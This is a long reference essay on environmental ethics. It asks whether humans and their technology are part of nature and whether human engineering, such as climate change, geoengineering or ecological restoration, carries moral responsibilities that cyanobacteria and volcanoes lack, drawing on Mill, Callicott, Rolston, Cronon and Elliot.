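# Does engineering power give humans moral responsibilities that nature lacks? The debate over whether humans are part of nature

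## The question and the distinctions it depends on

The ethics of large-scale engineering concerns what people owe to one another, and perhaps to other living things, when they have the power to change a whole species, ecosystem or planet. It belongs mainly to environmental ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how people should treat the rest of the natural world, and it draws on older work on blame, harm and risk. A recurring dispute is whether human technology needs special moral scrutiny. Living things and geological processes remade the Earth many times before humans existed, and nobody holds bacteria or volcanoes morally responsible for those changes. Some people think human technology is just the latest of these natural processes and should be treated the same way. Others think people are in a different position because they can foresee what they are doing to the planet.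 Proposals to cool the Earth on purpose, or to spread an engineered gene through a wild species, have given the dispute some practical urgency.

### Three changes to the whole planet

For roughly half its history, the Earth had almost no free oxygen in its air. Cyanobacteria, which are single-celled organisms, changed this by evolving a kind of photosynthesis that splits water and releases oxygen as waste. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* (Dodd, Li and colleagues, 2025) places the rise between about 2,430 and 2,060 million years ago. Oxygen started at around a millionth of its present level and later peaked at between 1 and 40 per cent of it. Oxygen makes up 21 per cent of today's air, so the peak was between about 0.2 and 8 per cent of the atmosphere. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* gives a figure of about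 1 per cent.

Oxygen was poisonous to most of the microbes then alive. It also reacted with methane, a greenhouse gas that had helped keep the planet warm, and this probably contributed to ice ages in which glaciers came close to the Equator. Algeo and Shen (2023) explain in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* that direct evidence of extinction among the microbes of that era is scant, and that geologists infer the die-off from what oxygen does to unprotected cells. Popular accounts such as Grist's nevertheless present a vast mass extinction as established fact. Some lineages that cannot tolerate oxygen survive today in places without it, such as hot springs and deep-sea vents. Every animal benefits from the change, because complex life could not have arisen without the energy that this photosynthesis supplies. Nautilus' *The Bacteria That Revolutionized the World* (2024)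 makes this point.

Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, worked much faster. It erupted on 15 June 1991 and injected nearly 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *The Cataclysmic 1991 Eruption of Mount Pinatubo, Philippines* (1997). *Revisiting the hemispheric asymmetry in midlatitude ozone changes* gives 14 to 20 million tonnes. The gas turned into fine droplets of sulfuric acid, which reflect sunlight. USGS puts the resulting drop in global temperature at about 0.5 °C between 1991 and 1993, while *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* gives 0.3 °C. Swain, Osprey and colleagues (2026) found in *Major volcanic eruptions episodically disrupted the continuity of polar warming* that the eruption held back Arctic warming for four or five years before the warming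 resumed.

The eruption killed 847 people. Many died when roofs collapsed under ash made heavy by rain from a typhoon that crossed the area at the same time. ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, lists 42,000 homes and 800 square kilometres of farmland destroyed. About 20,000 Aeta, an indigenous people who lived on the volcano's slopes, lost their homeland. Ash and mud near the volcano, rather than the global cooling, caused all these losses.

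The present warming comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, the climate scientist Piers Forster and an international group (2026) calculate that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 average in 2025, and that this figure is rising by 0.27 °C a decade. They attribute 1.24 °C of the 1.26 °C average warming observed for 2016–2025 to people. Greenhouse gas emissions averaged a record 54.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year over 2015–2024. Warming is expected to pass 1.5 °C in about four years, according to Earth System Science Data, the journal that published the study. Every eleven to nineteen years, human activity at the current rate warms the planet by as much as the Pinatubo eruption cooled it, depending on which estimate of the cooling is right. Carbon dioxide also does not drop out of the air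 in a couple of years, as the volcano's droplets did.

The victims of this warming are harder to list than Pinatubo's, since they live all over the world and many are not yet born. Algeo and Shen write that the first extinctions caused directly by climate change have begun, though habitat loss still causes most extinctions. The number of days with marine heatwaves more than tripled between 1991 and 2025. The poorest people are likely to suffer most.

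Dorion Sagan argues in a 2020 essay that cyanobacteria changed the atmosphere's composition by orders of magnitude more than humans have, and that calling the current geological age the "Anthropocene" therefore exaggerates how unusual people are. (The essay also offers an alternative explanation of global warming, which Forster's figures contradict, but the comparison does not depend on it.) The order is different for speed, since the rise in oxygen took about 370 million years, the warming has taken less than two centuries, and Pinatubo's cooling took months. Neither the size nor the speed of these changes explains why people hold oil companies responsible but not Pinatubo.

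### Causes, blame and duties

Responsibility has several senses. Causal responsibility means having brought something about, whether or not blame makes sense. Cyanobacteria, a volcano and a power station can all be causally responsible for something, and science can investigate how far they are. Usually each is only one of several causes. Cyanobacteria or their ancestors were producing oxygen long before it built up. Traces of brief pulses go back as far as 2.9 billion years, but for most of that time the chemistry of the young Earth absorbed the gas. Dodd and colleagues find signs that a greater supply of phosphorus, a nutrient, helped oxygen to build up. At Pinatubo, the typhoon and weak roofs contributed to the harm along with the volcano. The present rate of warming is due partly to greenhouse gases and partly to a weakening of the cooling effect of air pollution.

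Moral responsibility means being properly open to praise, blame or a demand for justification. It usually requires a causal connection, but that isn't enough. In a lecture reported in Seattle Astronomy's *Grinspoon* (2017), the astrobiologist David Grinspoon joked that the cyanobacteria presumably never discussed ruining the world. Asked what humans have that the bacteria lacked, Grinspoon (2017), in *Earth in Human Hands*, lists awareness, intention, collaboration and "maybe a sense of responsibility". Quanta Magazine's *How Humanity Amplified Life's Quest for Energy* (2025) likewise contrasts cyanobacteria, whose effects were accidental, with a species that can alter the biosphere consciously.

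An agent can have some items on such a list and lack others. Grist's account adds that the bacteria could not have stopped even if they had known what they were doing, so knowledge would not have given them control. Humanity today has plenty of knowledge, but how much control it has is uncertain. Grinspoon describes its predicament as "global influence without global control". Anyone who wants to hold people responsible for the climate faces the difficult question of whether, and how much, to blame someone who understands a harm but can't stop it alone.

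Blame concerns past actions, while forward-looking responsibility is a duty to look after something from now on. A person can have that duty without having done anything wrong. Grinspoon's example is the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. For decades manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, a family of chemicals, in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists trying to explain the chemistry of Venus then realised that chlorine destroys ozone, and others worked out that these chemicals were depleting the ozone layer. A firm that sold refrigerators before that discovery is hard to blame, but its successors could still have a duty to switch chemicals. Industry did switch, under an international agreement called the Montreal Protocol.

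Nobody was to blame for the eruption of Pinatubo. But Philippine and American scientists were watching the mountain, and their forecasts got people out in time, saving at least 5,000 lives. If they had seen the signs and kept quiet, the families of the dead would have had a serious complaint against them, though none against the volcano. Joseph Moore makes a much stronger claim in *Climate Change, Planetary Health and the Deep Significance of the Anthropocene*. Moore imagines that people have undone the present warming and that natural forces then begin to push the Earth towards an ice age. Humans would know how to prevent it, so leaving nature alone would itself be a choice, and Moore holds that responsibility comes with that knowledge and ability. But the forecasters had taken on the job of warning people, so someone can accept that they had a duty to speak and still deny that humanity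 has a duty to prevent an ice age.

A responsibility must belong to someone, and it is often owed to someone. A moral agent is a being that can be held responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being or thing that can be wronged, or whose good counts morally for its own sake. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is the standard example of a patient that isn't an agent, because it can be wronged but can't yet be held responsible for what it does.

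The three planetary changes differ in whether they have agents and patients. Pinatubo clearly had patients, the dead and the displaced, but no identifiable agent. The oxygen rise had no obvious agent either, and it is doubtful whether it had patients, since the dead were microbes. Calling them "victims" here means only that oxygen killed them, and leaves open whether their deaths mattered morally. The present warming has both agents and patients on any ordinary account, but it is less clear who the agents are. Moore says that those who share the knowledge of how to change the climate are collectively responsible. That group includes governments, oil firms, commuters and climate scientists, who differ enormously in what they emit and in what they could stop. Humanity as a whole has never met to decide anything, and it takes an argument to show that it can be an agent in the way that a person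 or perhaps a company can.

### Engineering and its side effects

Large-scale engineering means deliberate technical change to a whole species, ecosystem or planetary process. The closest established term is geoengineering, which covers the planetary part. *Geoengineering the Climate* (Keith 2000) defines it as intentional large-scale manipulation of the environment, where the environmental change is the main goal and not a side effect. Ornamental gardening is intentional but too small to qualify. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are large enough, but they don't qualify because they are a side effect of producing energy.

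By this test the bacteria were not engineers, although Earth Island Journal's *Welcome to the Anthropocene* (2013) calls them "the first geoengineers". Pinatubo was not an engineer either, though its droplets cooled the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, which proposed solar geoengineering would do deliberately. Industrial warming also falls outside the definition because it is a large side effect of ordinary activity such as driving and heating.

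Intent can distinguish two physically identical acts. Keith recounts that early in the twentieth century the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius expected carbon dioxide from industry to warm the climate and extend farming northwards, and that another writer of the period, Eckholm, speculated about raising emissions on purpose. Burning coal to warm the Arctic would count as large-scale engineering, while burning the same coal to run a mill would not, even though the ice would melt just as fast. Keith also notes that Soviet researchers took a lasting interest in removing the Arctic sea ice to warm Russia. That idea had both scale and intent, but it was meant to improve on nature, whereas most recent proposals aim to counter damage that people have already done.

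The boundary is blurry in places. Keith (2001) gives the example of planting trees to absorb carbon dioxide, which many people regard as green and low-tech. On a scale that would absorb a significant fraction of emissions, it would begin to look like planetary engineering. The boundary is also less clear when people know what effects their actions have. Grinspoon sorts planetary changes into random, biological, inadvertent and intentional ones, and puts today's warming among the inadvertent. A 1966 report by the US National Academy of Sciences already discussed warming from carbon dioxide, in a chapter on the "inadvertent" modification of the atmosphere. An effect that official reports have described for sixty years is not an accident in the way the oxygen rise was, even if nobody burns petrol to cause it. Ethicists have long disputed whether a harm that people foresee but don't aim at is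 easier to justify than one they intend, and calling the warming a side effect does not settle that question.

### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about the ethics of engineering tend to slide between four separate questions.

- Are humans and the things they make part of nature? Much depends on whether "nature" means everything that obeys natural law, cities included, or only what human culture and technology did not produce.
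- Who can be responsible? This is about moral agents: what a being must understand or control before blame makes sense, and whether a company, a state or a species can qualify.
- Who or what can be owed something? Here the candidates are moral patients, and they range from people and animals to microbes, forests, whole species and a lifeless planet such as Mars.
- What does uncertainty do to duty? People who alter an ecosystem or a climate can't foresee all the results, and it is not obvious whether ignorance excuses them, obliges them to hold back, or sometimes neither.

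A remark like "the bacteria did it first" bears directly only on whether human influence is new in nature, though it seems to bear on all four questions.

Suppose a man dams a stream, beavers dam another in the next valley, and both dams flood the meadow below. Even if everyone agrees that the man, his shovel and his dam are as much a part of nature as the beavers are, the meadow's owner may still think it fair to blame the man and silly to blame the beavers, perhaps because only the man could have read a letter warning him about the flood. The agreement neither supports nor refutes the owner's view, since two natural things can differ in what they are able to understand. It also leaves open whether the voles that drowned in the meadow had any claim on the man, or whether only the owner did. If an engineer had told him beforehand that the chance of a flood was one in fifty, knowing that he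 is part of nature would not help decide whether he should have gone ahead. A neighbour who insists that the man stands outside nature must still explain why that makes him answerable, what the man owes the voles, and how much risk he was entitled to run with someone else's meadow.

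## Whether humans and their technology are part of nature

### Mill's two senses

In his 1874 essay *Nature*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished two main meanings of the word "nature". In the broad sense, nature is everything that exists or happens, together with its causes. In the narrow sense, it is only what happens without human agency.

Everything people make belongs to nature in the broad sense, because people can only use powers that things already have. A ship floats by the same laws as a tree that the wind has uprooted and blown into the water. According to Mill, an engineer only moves things into position, and the weight of stone or the pressure of steam then does the work. Mill considers the planning natural too, since he counts will and intelligence among the powers of nature.

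The Stoics and many later moralists told people to follow nature. Mill argues that in the broad sense of "nature" this advice is empty, because nobody can break the laws of nature. A man who swallows poison obeys them as fully as a man who eats bread. Mill grants that it is useful to study these laws and apply them. Someone crossing a narrow bridge without a parapet, for example, can use the laws of balance to avoid falling into the river. But this knowledge helps people achieve whatever they want, good or bad, so they can't learn from it what is right.

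In the narrow sense, Mill thinks the advice is irrational and immoral. It is irrational because every human action changes the spontaneous course of things, and useful actions improve it. Digging, ploughing, building and wearing clothes would all break the rule. It is immoral because storms, famines and diseases kill and torture people on a scale that no criminal has matched, so anyone who imitated them would be a monster. Some people reply that these disasters serve a good purpose, but Mill answers that even if they did, nobody thinks people would do good by copying them.

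This disposes of nature as a model for conduct. It also disposes of one use of "the bacteria did it first", since the fact that cyanobacteria transformed the atmosphere gives nobody a reason to transform it again. But Mill goes too fast in claiming that all praise of human skill is "so much dispraise of Nature". A farmer can be glad of a lightning rod and still enjoy thunderstorms. Someone who accepts Mill's whole argument can also want to leave an old forest alone, because leaving it alone isn't the same as imitating it. (Whether a planted forest would be worth less is a further question.)

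Mill defines the narrow sense of "nature" sometimes as what happens without human agency and sometimes as what happens without "voluntary and intentional" human agency. Both definitions give the same result for ships and wild forests, but not for global warming, which people cause but hardly anyone intends. Most later writers ask instead whether something is a product of human culture and technology. By that test, global warming is not natural in the narrow sense, but it isn't an artefact either, because nobody made it for a purpose.

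### Callicott's argument from Darwin

J. Baird Callicott, an American environmental philosopher, thinks that opposing nature to human works is a mistake that Darwin exposed. The philosopher Paul Veatch Moriarty, in *Nature Naturalized*, a 2007 reply, quotes Callicott's conclusion that "the works of man, however precocious, are as natural as those of beavers". The argument runs roughly like this:

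1. Humans evolved by natural selection, as every other species did.
2. So humans are a natural species, and in this respect they don't differ in essence from the rest.
3. The things that other species build, such as beaver dams and termite mounds, are natural.
4. So the things that humans build are natural too.

Moriarty's first reply is that "natural" changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion. The conclusion is true in the broad sense, but Mill's opponents would accept it, as would anyone who doesn't think dams are supernatural. To show that human works are natural in the narrow sense, the argument has to use that sense throughout. It then amounts to saying that because human culture did not produce the human species, it did not produce the works of humans either, which obviously doesn't follow.

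Callicott knows that "nature" has two senses, but he worries that the narrow one, which excludes human culture, depends on a belief in the supernatural. Christian tradition held that God made humans alone in the divine image, and Greek philosophers held that humans alone were rational. If culture is the work of a rational soul, and the soul is supernatural, then the line between nature and culture is the old line between nature and the supernatural. Someone who rejects souls should therefore reject the narrow sense as well. Moriarty once asked Callicott whether this was his worry, and Callicott said yes.

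To test it, Moriarty borrows a distinction from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Sometimes one use of a word depends on another. A healthy diet, for example, is one that keeps a body healthy, so "healthy" can't be explained for food without mentioning bodies. The question is whether the narrow sense of "natural" depends on the broad one in the same way. Calling thunder natural in the broad sense means that no god causes it, while calling a rock arch a natural bridge in the narrow sense means that erosion made it rather than builders. The narrow sense would depend on the broad one only if "built by people" meant something like "built by gods".

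Moriarty shows that one can distinguish nature from human culture without believing in anything supernatural. The biologist J. T. Bonner defined culture as the passing on of information through behaviour, especially teaching and learning, rather than through genes. That definition doesn't require a soul, and Bonner was writing about animals. Nature in the narrow sense is then whatever human culture did not produce. Naturalness in this sense comes in degrees, because culture may have shaped a thing a little or a lot.

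He adds that Darwin relied on the contrast. *On the Origin of Species* introduces natural selection by comparing it with the selection that breeders carry out, and Darwin calls it as superior to human efforts "as the works of Nature are to those of Art". So the narrow sense can hardly be pre-Darwinian. But the comparison persuades readers because breeders and harsh winters both let some variants reproduce and not others. Darwin needed the two kinds of selection to be distinct but similar enough for one to explain the other, so both Callicott and Moriarty can cite him in support.

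Another of Moriarty's arguments is weaker. He asks what isn't natural if a Manhattan skyscraper is, and concludes that a word covering everything has no useful meaning. But the broad sense of "natural" still excludes ghosts and miracles, and Moriarty himself thinks it worth claiming that neither exists.

Keeling (2008), in *Does the Idea of Wilderness Need a Defence?*, follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in asking how people use the words "nature" and "natural". It would be odd to call the reservoir behind a hydroelectric dam a natural lake, or to show someone a picture of Times Square as an example of nature photography. Yet nobody finds it odd that human biology is one of the natural sciences. Keeling argues that saying "the Golden Gate Bridge is not natural" just reminds a listener how the word is used in such settings, so someone who replies that all bridges are natural has changed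 the subject.

I think that is right about most conversations — 

so a defender of Callicott might answer — but a word can be perfectly clear and still do harm. Callicott (2000), in *Contemporary Criticisms of the Received Wilderness Idea*, compares "wilderness" with "babes" and "ladies" as names for women. Everybody knows whom those words pick out, and feminists had good reason to object to them anyway. Ordinary usage therefore shows that the narrow sense is intelligible, and leaves open whether people would be better off without it.

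### Whether it helps to think of humans as part of nature

Callicott's objection is partly moral. In *My Reply*, an answer to critics, Callicott follows the conservationist Aldo Leopold, who described people as "fellow voyagers" with other creatures in evolution. Callicott hopes that people who see themselves this way will feel kinship with other species and stop trying to master them.

But the same belief can support the opposite conclusion. Moriarty's example is Cumberland Island, off the coast of the US state of Georgia, where a bill in Congress would have opened a road through a protected wilderness so that visitors could reach historic houses. Janet Ferguson, whose family once owned much of the island, defended the human presence there by saying that people are part of nature and always have been. Moriarty quotes the Australian philosopher Val Plumwood's general point that a person who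 feels at one with the rainforest may adopt the forest's needs as their own, but may equally well mistake their own needs for the forest's.

Callicott offers a way to condemn destruction without appealing to untouched nature. Callicott says people should disturb the living communities around them only at normal scales of space and time. A fire that clears a hillside is normal, but an extinction rate like today's is not, and the possibility that life will recover in 50 million years doesn't excuse it. This rule is more useful than "leave no trace" because it allows farming and forestry. However, Callicott bases the normal scales on "natural disturbances", where "natural" has to mean "not caused by humans". Callicott could refer to fires, floods and other species instead, but the rule would still depend on the distinction between disturbances that humans cause and those they don't.

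### The case for continuity

The comparison with beavers is also a claim about biology. Ecologists use the term "ecosystem engineer", which Clive Jones, John Lawton and Moshe Shachak introduced in 1994, for a species that physically changes its surroundings and so alters the resources available to other species. The beaver is the textbook case, because its dam turns a stream into a pond, drowning trees and making a home for frogs and fish. Trees and corals change their surroundings with their own bodies, by casting shade or building reefs. The American philosopher Holmes Rolston III, Callicott's main opponent here, accepts many such examples. In *Technology versus Nature*, he mentions zebra and wildebeest that change which grasses grow on the Serengeti, and tree roots that break rock into soil.

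Engineers in this sense don't need to intend anything, so the term covers far more than people who plan large-scale projects, and it clearly includes cyanobacteria.

Some biologists, including John Odling-Smee and Kevin Laland, argue that when organisms alter their surroundings, they also alter the conditions under which natural selection acts on their descendants, a process called niche construction. This happens to people too. Where communities kept cattle for milk, a gene variant that lets adults digest milk spread widely. Other biologists accept such cases but reply that standard evolutionary theory already covers them and needs no new name for them. The milk example is awkward for Rolston, who writes that humans reshape their environments instead of being genetically reshaped to fit them, because in this case humans did both.

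Rolston also wrote in the 1990s that wild animals have no cultures that accumulate, citing researchers who doubted whether chimpanzees pass on culture at all. Evidence since then has weakened this claim. In 1999 Andrew Whiten and other primatologists listed 39 behaviours, such as particular ways of using tools, that were common in some chimpanzee communities and missing from others for no apparent ecological reason. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues described an experiment in which bumblebees had to take two steps to open a puzzle box. No bee worked it out alone in up to 24 days. The experimenters then trained a few bees, and some untrained bees learned the solution from them. Learning from others what an animal apparently can't discover for itself is one ingredient of a culture that accumulates.

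The broadest version of the continuity view comes from the Earth sciences. The geologist Peter Haff uses "technosphere" for the world's power grids, roads, factories, communications and institutions, together with the people who run them. Haff treats the technosphere as a single planetary system, comparable to the atmosphere or the biosphere (all living things), and holds that people are parts of it and can't control it. Likavčan's *The Grass of the Universe* (2025) draws on Haff and argues that the technosphere is a temporary layer that will have to be reabsorbed into the biosphere.

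Likavčan starts by asking why astronomers have found no trace of alien civilisations. One proposed answer is that exponential growth exhausts a planet before its inhabitants can spread through the galaxy. If so, technology has to stay within ecological limits, much as an organism does. There are many other explanations, so this is weak evidence about technology on Earth. And depending on the biosphere doesn't make technology the same sort of thing as the biosphere. Rolston agrees that people will always need air, soil and pollinating insects, and calls nature a womb that humans never entirely leave. Haff's picture is useful for tracking energy and materials, but it treats both a furnace and the manager who decides whether to light it as just components.

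### Differences of kind and of degree

Rolston (1991), in *The Wilderness Idea Reaffirmed*, calls Callicott's view "a metaphysical confusion". His favourite illustration compares geese with the Boeing 777. Both fly by the same laws of aerodynamics, and Rolston grants that the goose is as impressive as the plane. But a goose gets its wings through its genes, while up to 248 teams worked on the 777's three million parts, relying on centuries of accumulated knowledge about things like smelting aluminium and raising capital. Rolston thinks that calling both equally natural and stopping there misses everything worth explaining. In his view, culture came out of nature but has since become separate from it. *Rolston's Conserving Natural Values*, a set of course notes, records the related charge that Callicott's side confuses what a thing is now with where it came from.

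Callicott is drawn to this argument but calls the disagreement "a matter of emphasis". He points out that humans have the bodies of primates and most of their feelings, from jealousy to joy, and that skyscrapers and bulldozers look fragile compared with the forces that move continents. Those points are true, but Rolston never denied them. Callicott emphasizes how humans resemble other animals, while Rolston emphasizes how they differ. It helps to examine the supposed differences one at a time.

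Humans differ from other animals only in degree in passing on information without genes, since chimpanzees and bees do it too. Accumulation is harder to classify. Many animals learn from each other, but no known animal tradition has kept adding improvements for hundreds of generations. Moriarty credits human accumulation to language and writing, and he thinks that without them people would have no need to separate nature from culture. If animals have a little of what humans have a lot of, the difference is still one of degree, but it may work like a threshold, because knowledge can keep growing once each generation adds more than it forgets.

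Humans are unusual in how quickly they change their methods, a difference of degree that people often describe wrongly. Rapid effects on the planet are not unusual, as the eruption of Pinatubo showed. In Callicott's summary of Rolston, genes mutate at random and selection weeds them out slowly, while people deliberately revise ideas and pass them on within a lifetime. Cyanobacteria have released oxygen in the same basic way for billions of years, whereas manufacturers in rich countries gave up most uses of chlorofluorocarbons about twenty years after chemists warned about them.

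Foresight is the best candidate for a difference of kind between humans and other animals. Rolston concedes that beavers may intend to build their dams, but jokes that if they could draw up blueprints, estimate the power output, and refuse a building permit until the plan included a fish ladder for salmon, they would no longer be beavers. Other animals do some planning, since apes and crows can prepare for a future need. Refusing the permit is different because it requires understanding an objection made on behalf of the salmon and acting on it. There is no good evidence that any other animal does this with its building projects, and doing so seems to require language.

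Callicott doesn't really dispute that humans are special in this way. In a passage Moriarty quotes, he says human culture has developed so far that it is "more a difference in kind than a difference in degree". He only denies that this difference puts people outside nature. The two sides agree here about most of the facts and are arguing over which word to use.

A difference of degree can also be worth marking. Keeling notes that nothing lasts forever, yet road planners still need to tell permanent roads from temporary ones. The boundary between natural and artificial can likewise be gradual and still useful, as long as nobody expects it to answer a question about blame or duty by itself.

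### Five test cases

A beaver dam, a concrete dam, a cow, a bison and a city are all natural in the broad sense. In the narrow sense only some of them are, and the line is not always clear.

Even the beaver dam, which looks like the easiest case, can be hard to classify. Moriarty counts it as natural because he contrasts nature with human culture alone, but he says he wouldn't object to contrasting it with other animals' cultures too. A chimpanzee's learned tool would then be partly artificial, and perhaps the beaver dam would be too, if young beavers learn anything from their parents. Human intervention can also complicate the classification, as in Britain, where hunters wiped out beavers centuries ago and today's dams are built by descendants of beavers that conservationists brought back.

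Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River, is clearly a product of culture, but its surroundings are harder to classify. The water in the reservoir fell as rain and snow, the river carved the canyon walls, and engineers set the shoreline. Keeling is right that calling the reservoir a natural lake would mislead people, though a fish in it might be as wild as any other.

Moriarty places cows between bison and vacuum cleaners on a scale from natural to artificial. Breeders shaped cows for milk and meat, but they did not design organs such as the liver. Bison are more natural than dairy cows, but hunters in the nineteenth century reduced the species to a few hundred animals, ranchers then bred many of the survivors and crossed some with cattle, and managers now decide how large most herds may grow. People have had little effect on the bison's behaviour and anatomy but a great effect on its numbers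 and location. A single score for naturalness would hide this difference, so it is better to specify which feature of the animal one is judging.

Moriarty remarks that nobody seriously plans a weekend in Manhattan to get back to nature. But weeds grow in the pavement there without anyone's help. People are also partly natural and partly cultural. Moriarty says that a person's haircut comes from culture and their heart mostly doesn't, although culture may have a lot to do with their heart disease.

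The course notes on Rolston's work also list a third sense, in which something is natural if it fits in with its surroundings and doesn't overwhelm them. In this sense, a beaver pond and a well-kept traditional farm might both be natural, while a giant dam might not. This is close to what Callicott wants from the rule about scale, but it is a judgement about how people should live and doesn't depend on who made something.

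### Whose history the narrow sense leaves out

The narrow sense has also obscured the people who lived on land considered wild. The US Wilderness Act of 1964 defines wilderness as land "where man himself is a visitor who does not remain", but much of the land that Americans came to see this way had been inhabited until shortly before, as the historian William Cronon notes in *The Trouble with Wilderness; or, Getting Back to the Wrong Nature* (1995). He shows that the admiration for wilderness is fairly recent. In the eighteenth century the word suggested a wasteland, and Romantic writers and nostalgia for the frontier later made it sacred. The movement to create parks came soon after the last wars against Native Americans, whom the government forced onto reservations, and tourists could then admire the empty land as though it had always been empty. The Blackfeet had given up land in what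 is now Glacier National Park under a treaty that preserved their right to hunt there, yet officials were still accusing them of poaching when Cronon was writing.

Callicott writes that Native Americans shaped plant and animal communities in ways that included farming, irrigation, deliberate burning and constant hunting. Robert Marshall, a leading campaigner for wilderness in the 1930s, had believed that they changed almost nothing. Estimates of how many people lived in the Americas before Columbus have since risen about tenfold, according to Callicott, who relies on the geographer William Denevan. After 1492, diseases from Europe and Africa killed as many as nine in ten. Even in 1750, after two and a half centuries of immigration, the population of the hemisphere was about 30 per cent below that of 1492. Scholars still dispute the totals but agree that the population collapsed. Explorers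 who found quiet forests in the interior were often seeing places that had recently lost most of their people, which Callicott calls an "artificial wilderness condition".

Callicott quotes the Indian historian Ramachandra Guha on a more recent case, Nagarhole National Park in southern India, which had about forty tigers and 6,000 tribal people. The forest department wanted to remove the people because they gathered fuel and caught small game, but it invited a large hotel chain to build inside the park.

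These charges are serious, but they show that people applied the narrow sense falsely, and they rely on that sense to do so. If Native Americans kept prairies open with fire, then human culture partly produced the prairies. Dropping the distinction would make that harder to say. The officials who called the land untouched had failed to count some human beings as human. Callicott describes a similar failure, in which settlers noticed the inhabitants but classed them as wildlife that could be hunted. The claim that humans are part of nature is harmless when it covers everyone, but when it was applied only to some people, it helped to excuse killing them.

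The charge does count against making naturalness the sole aim of policy. If any human trace spoils a place, the easiest way to improve it is to evict the people who live there. Callicott would rather call such places "biodiversity reserves" and manage them for species that can't live close to people. Rubber tappers in the Amazon could then stay wherever their work doesn't harm those species, while hikers might have to leave. The philosopher Joshua Duclos writes that argument over whether the idea of wilderness is sound has dominated the philosophical literature on wilderness for thirty years, and that some observers find the debate stale or misguided. Rolston (2002), in *Naturalizing Callicott*, complains that Callicott sees people managing landscapes everywhere and can no longer find "any integrity for nature on its own".

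### Whether nature has ended

In *The End of Nature* (1989), as Cronon summarises it, the journalist Bill McKibben argues that people have altered every place at once by changing the atmosphere, whereas earlier generations altered only particular places. He concludes that a nature independent of humanity no longer exists.

Cronon objects that this follows only if nature has to be pristine. On that definition, nature began to end wherever people first arrived, thousands of years before anyone burned coal. It would also mean that people could save nature only by disappearing, which is useless advice. He thinks the claim that we can end nature also flatters us, because some form of life will outlast us whatever we do. He still wants to keep the idea of a world that people didn't make, because he regards it as a check on human arrogance. He says a tree in a garden is as much its own thing as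 a tree in an ancient forest, even if someone planted it.

Keeling gives a different answer to the complaint that no untouched place remains, treating wilderness as an ideal, like justice or freedom, that places can approach more or less closely. People don't give up on justice because no society is perfectly just. Moriarty's version of the narrow sense, in which naturalness comes in degrees, similarly implies that a rainforest is still far more natural than a car park, even though both are warmer than they would have been. But McKibben was right that something changed. A fire set by hunters ten thousand years ago burned one valley and left the next alone, while the present warming has affected even places where nobody has ever lived.

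## Whether human making lowers the value of natural things

A planted forest can look just like one that grew by itself, and agreeing on what to call it doesn't settle whether it is worth less. Some environmental philosophers think it is. They hold that people can do something bad by remaking a place even if no person or animal ends up worse off and every species returns. Robert Elliot defends a weaker version of this claim, that remaking a natural thing destroys something valuable, as burning an old manuscript would even if everyone had a copy. Eric Katz defends a stronger version, that remaking a natural thing wrongs the thing itself, much as taking over a competent adult's affairs wrongs that adult even if the affairs then go better.

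### Elliot's perfect forgery

In his 1982 essay *Faking Nature*, the philosopher Robert Elliot imagines a company that wants to mine dunes for rutile, a titanium ore. Everyone in the example agrees that the dunes are valuable apart from any use people make of them. The company promises to restore them afterwards, so that the loss will only be temporary. Elliot calls the claim behind this promise the restoration thesis, which holds that re-creating something of equal value makes up for destroying the original. He had real disputes in mind, such as the one over sand mining on Fraser Island. Australia's deputy prime minister had suggested that mining there could resume once the public knew more about how companies reclaimed the land. An official inquiry had concluded that mining would permanently destroy the island's character as a wild refuge, even if every plant grew back.

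Restoration usually falls short, but Elliot supposes that this one succeeds so well that a close inspection finds no trace of the mine. If the dunes mattered only for the plants, animals and scenery they contain, the company would be right. Its opponents need to point to something that nobody can put back, and Elliot's candidate is the dunes' origin. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The value of a thing can depend partly on how it came to exist.
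2. People value wild places partly because human activity did not shape them.
3. A restored place lacks that history, however closely it resembles the original.
4. So even a perfect restoration does not bring back all of the value.

The company's engineer could object to the first premise by saying that two things exactly alike must be equally valuable. Elliot answers that this assumes what is in dispute, that only a thing's present features count. He imagines receiving a Vermeer for his birthday and then learning that it is an exact replica of a painting that no longer exists. He would be disappointed, and it wouldn't help to hear that nobody can see the difference. In another example, he treasures a delicate bone carving until he discovers that the bone came from someone killed to provide it.

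These examples don't all support the same conclusion. A Vermeer matters partly because a particular painter made it, but nobody made the original dunes. The carving repels people because of the murder, and a rebuilt dune might likewise be tainted by the mining that made the rebuilding necessary. But if a hurricane had flattened the dunes and volunteers had rebuilt them, the carving example would give no reason to value them less.

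Elliot concedes that people judge paintings partly by the artist's intentions and can't judge landscapes that way, but he argues that knowledge still shapes how people value landscapes. He had long admired a stand of tall, evenly spaced mountain ash, but thought less of it after he learned that foresters had planted it to replace a burned forest. However, this anecdote can't show that origin matters when the copy is perfect, because an expert would have recognised the plantation from its uniformity, which is a present feature of the trees.

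His better argument concerns deception. He imagines John, a man who loves wilderness, in three scenarios. In the first, a machine gives John the experience of hiking through wilderness. In the second, he walks through a plastic forest that he believes is real. In the third, he walks through a living forest that he thinks is ancient, though people replanted it after strip mining. Elliot holds that John is worse off than he realises in every case, but much less so in the replanted forest. John wants there to be a wilderness, and the feeling of being in one isn't a substitute. The argument is convincing about John, and it shows that someone can reasonably care about where a forest came from, but not that everyone should.

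Elliot also thinks that a forest which regrows by itself after mining is slightly less valuable than the old one, because the mining broke the continuity between them. But the eruption of Mount St Helens in 1980 also broke the continuity of the forests there, and few people value the new growth less because of it. Elliot must therefore be objecting to the fact that people caused the break. A critic might say that a forest in a national park is already an artefact if it survives only because the law protects it. Elliot replies that preventing damage differs from repairing it, because a park boundary keeps damage out without replacing what is inside.

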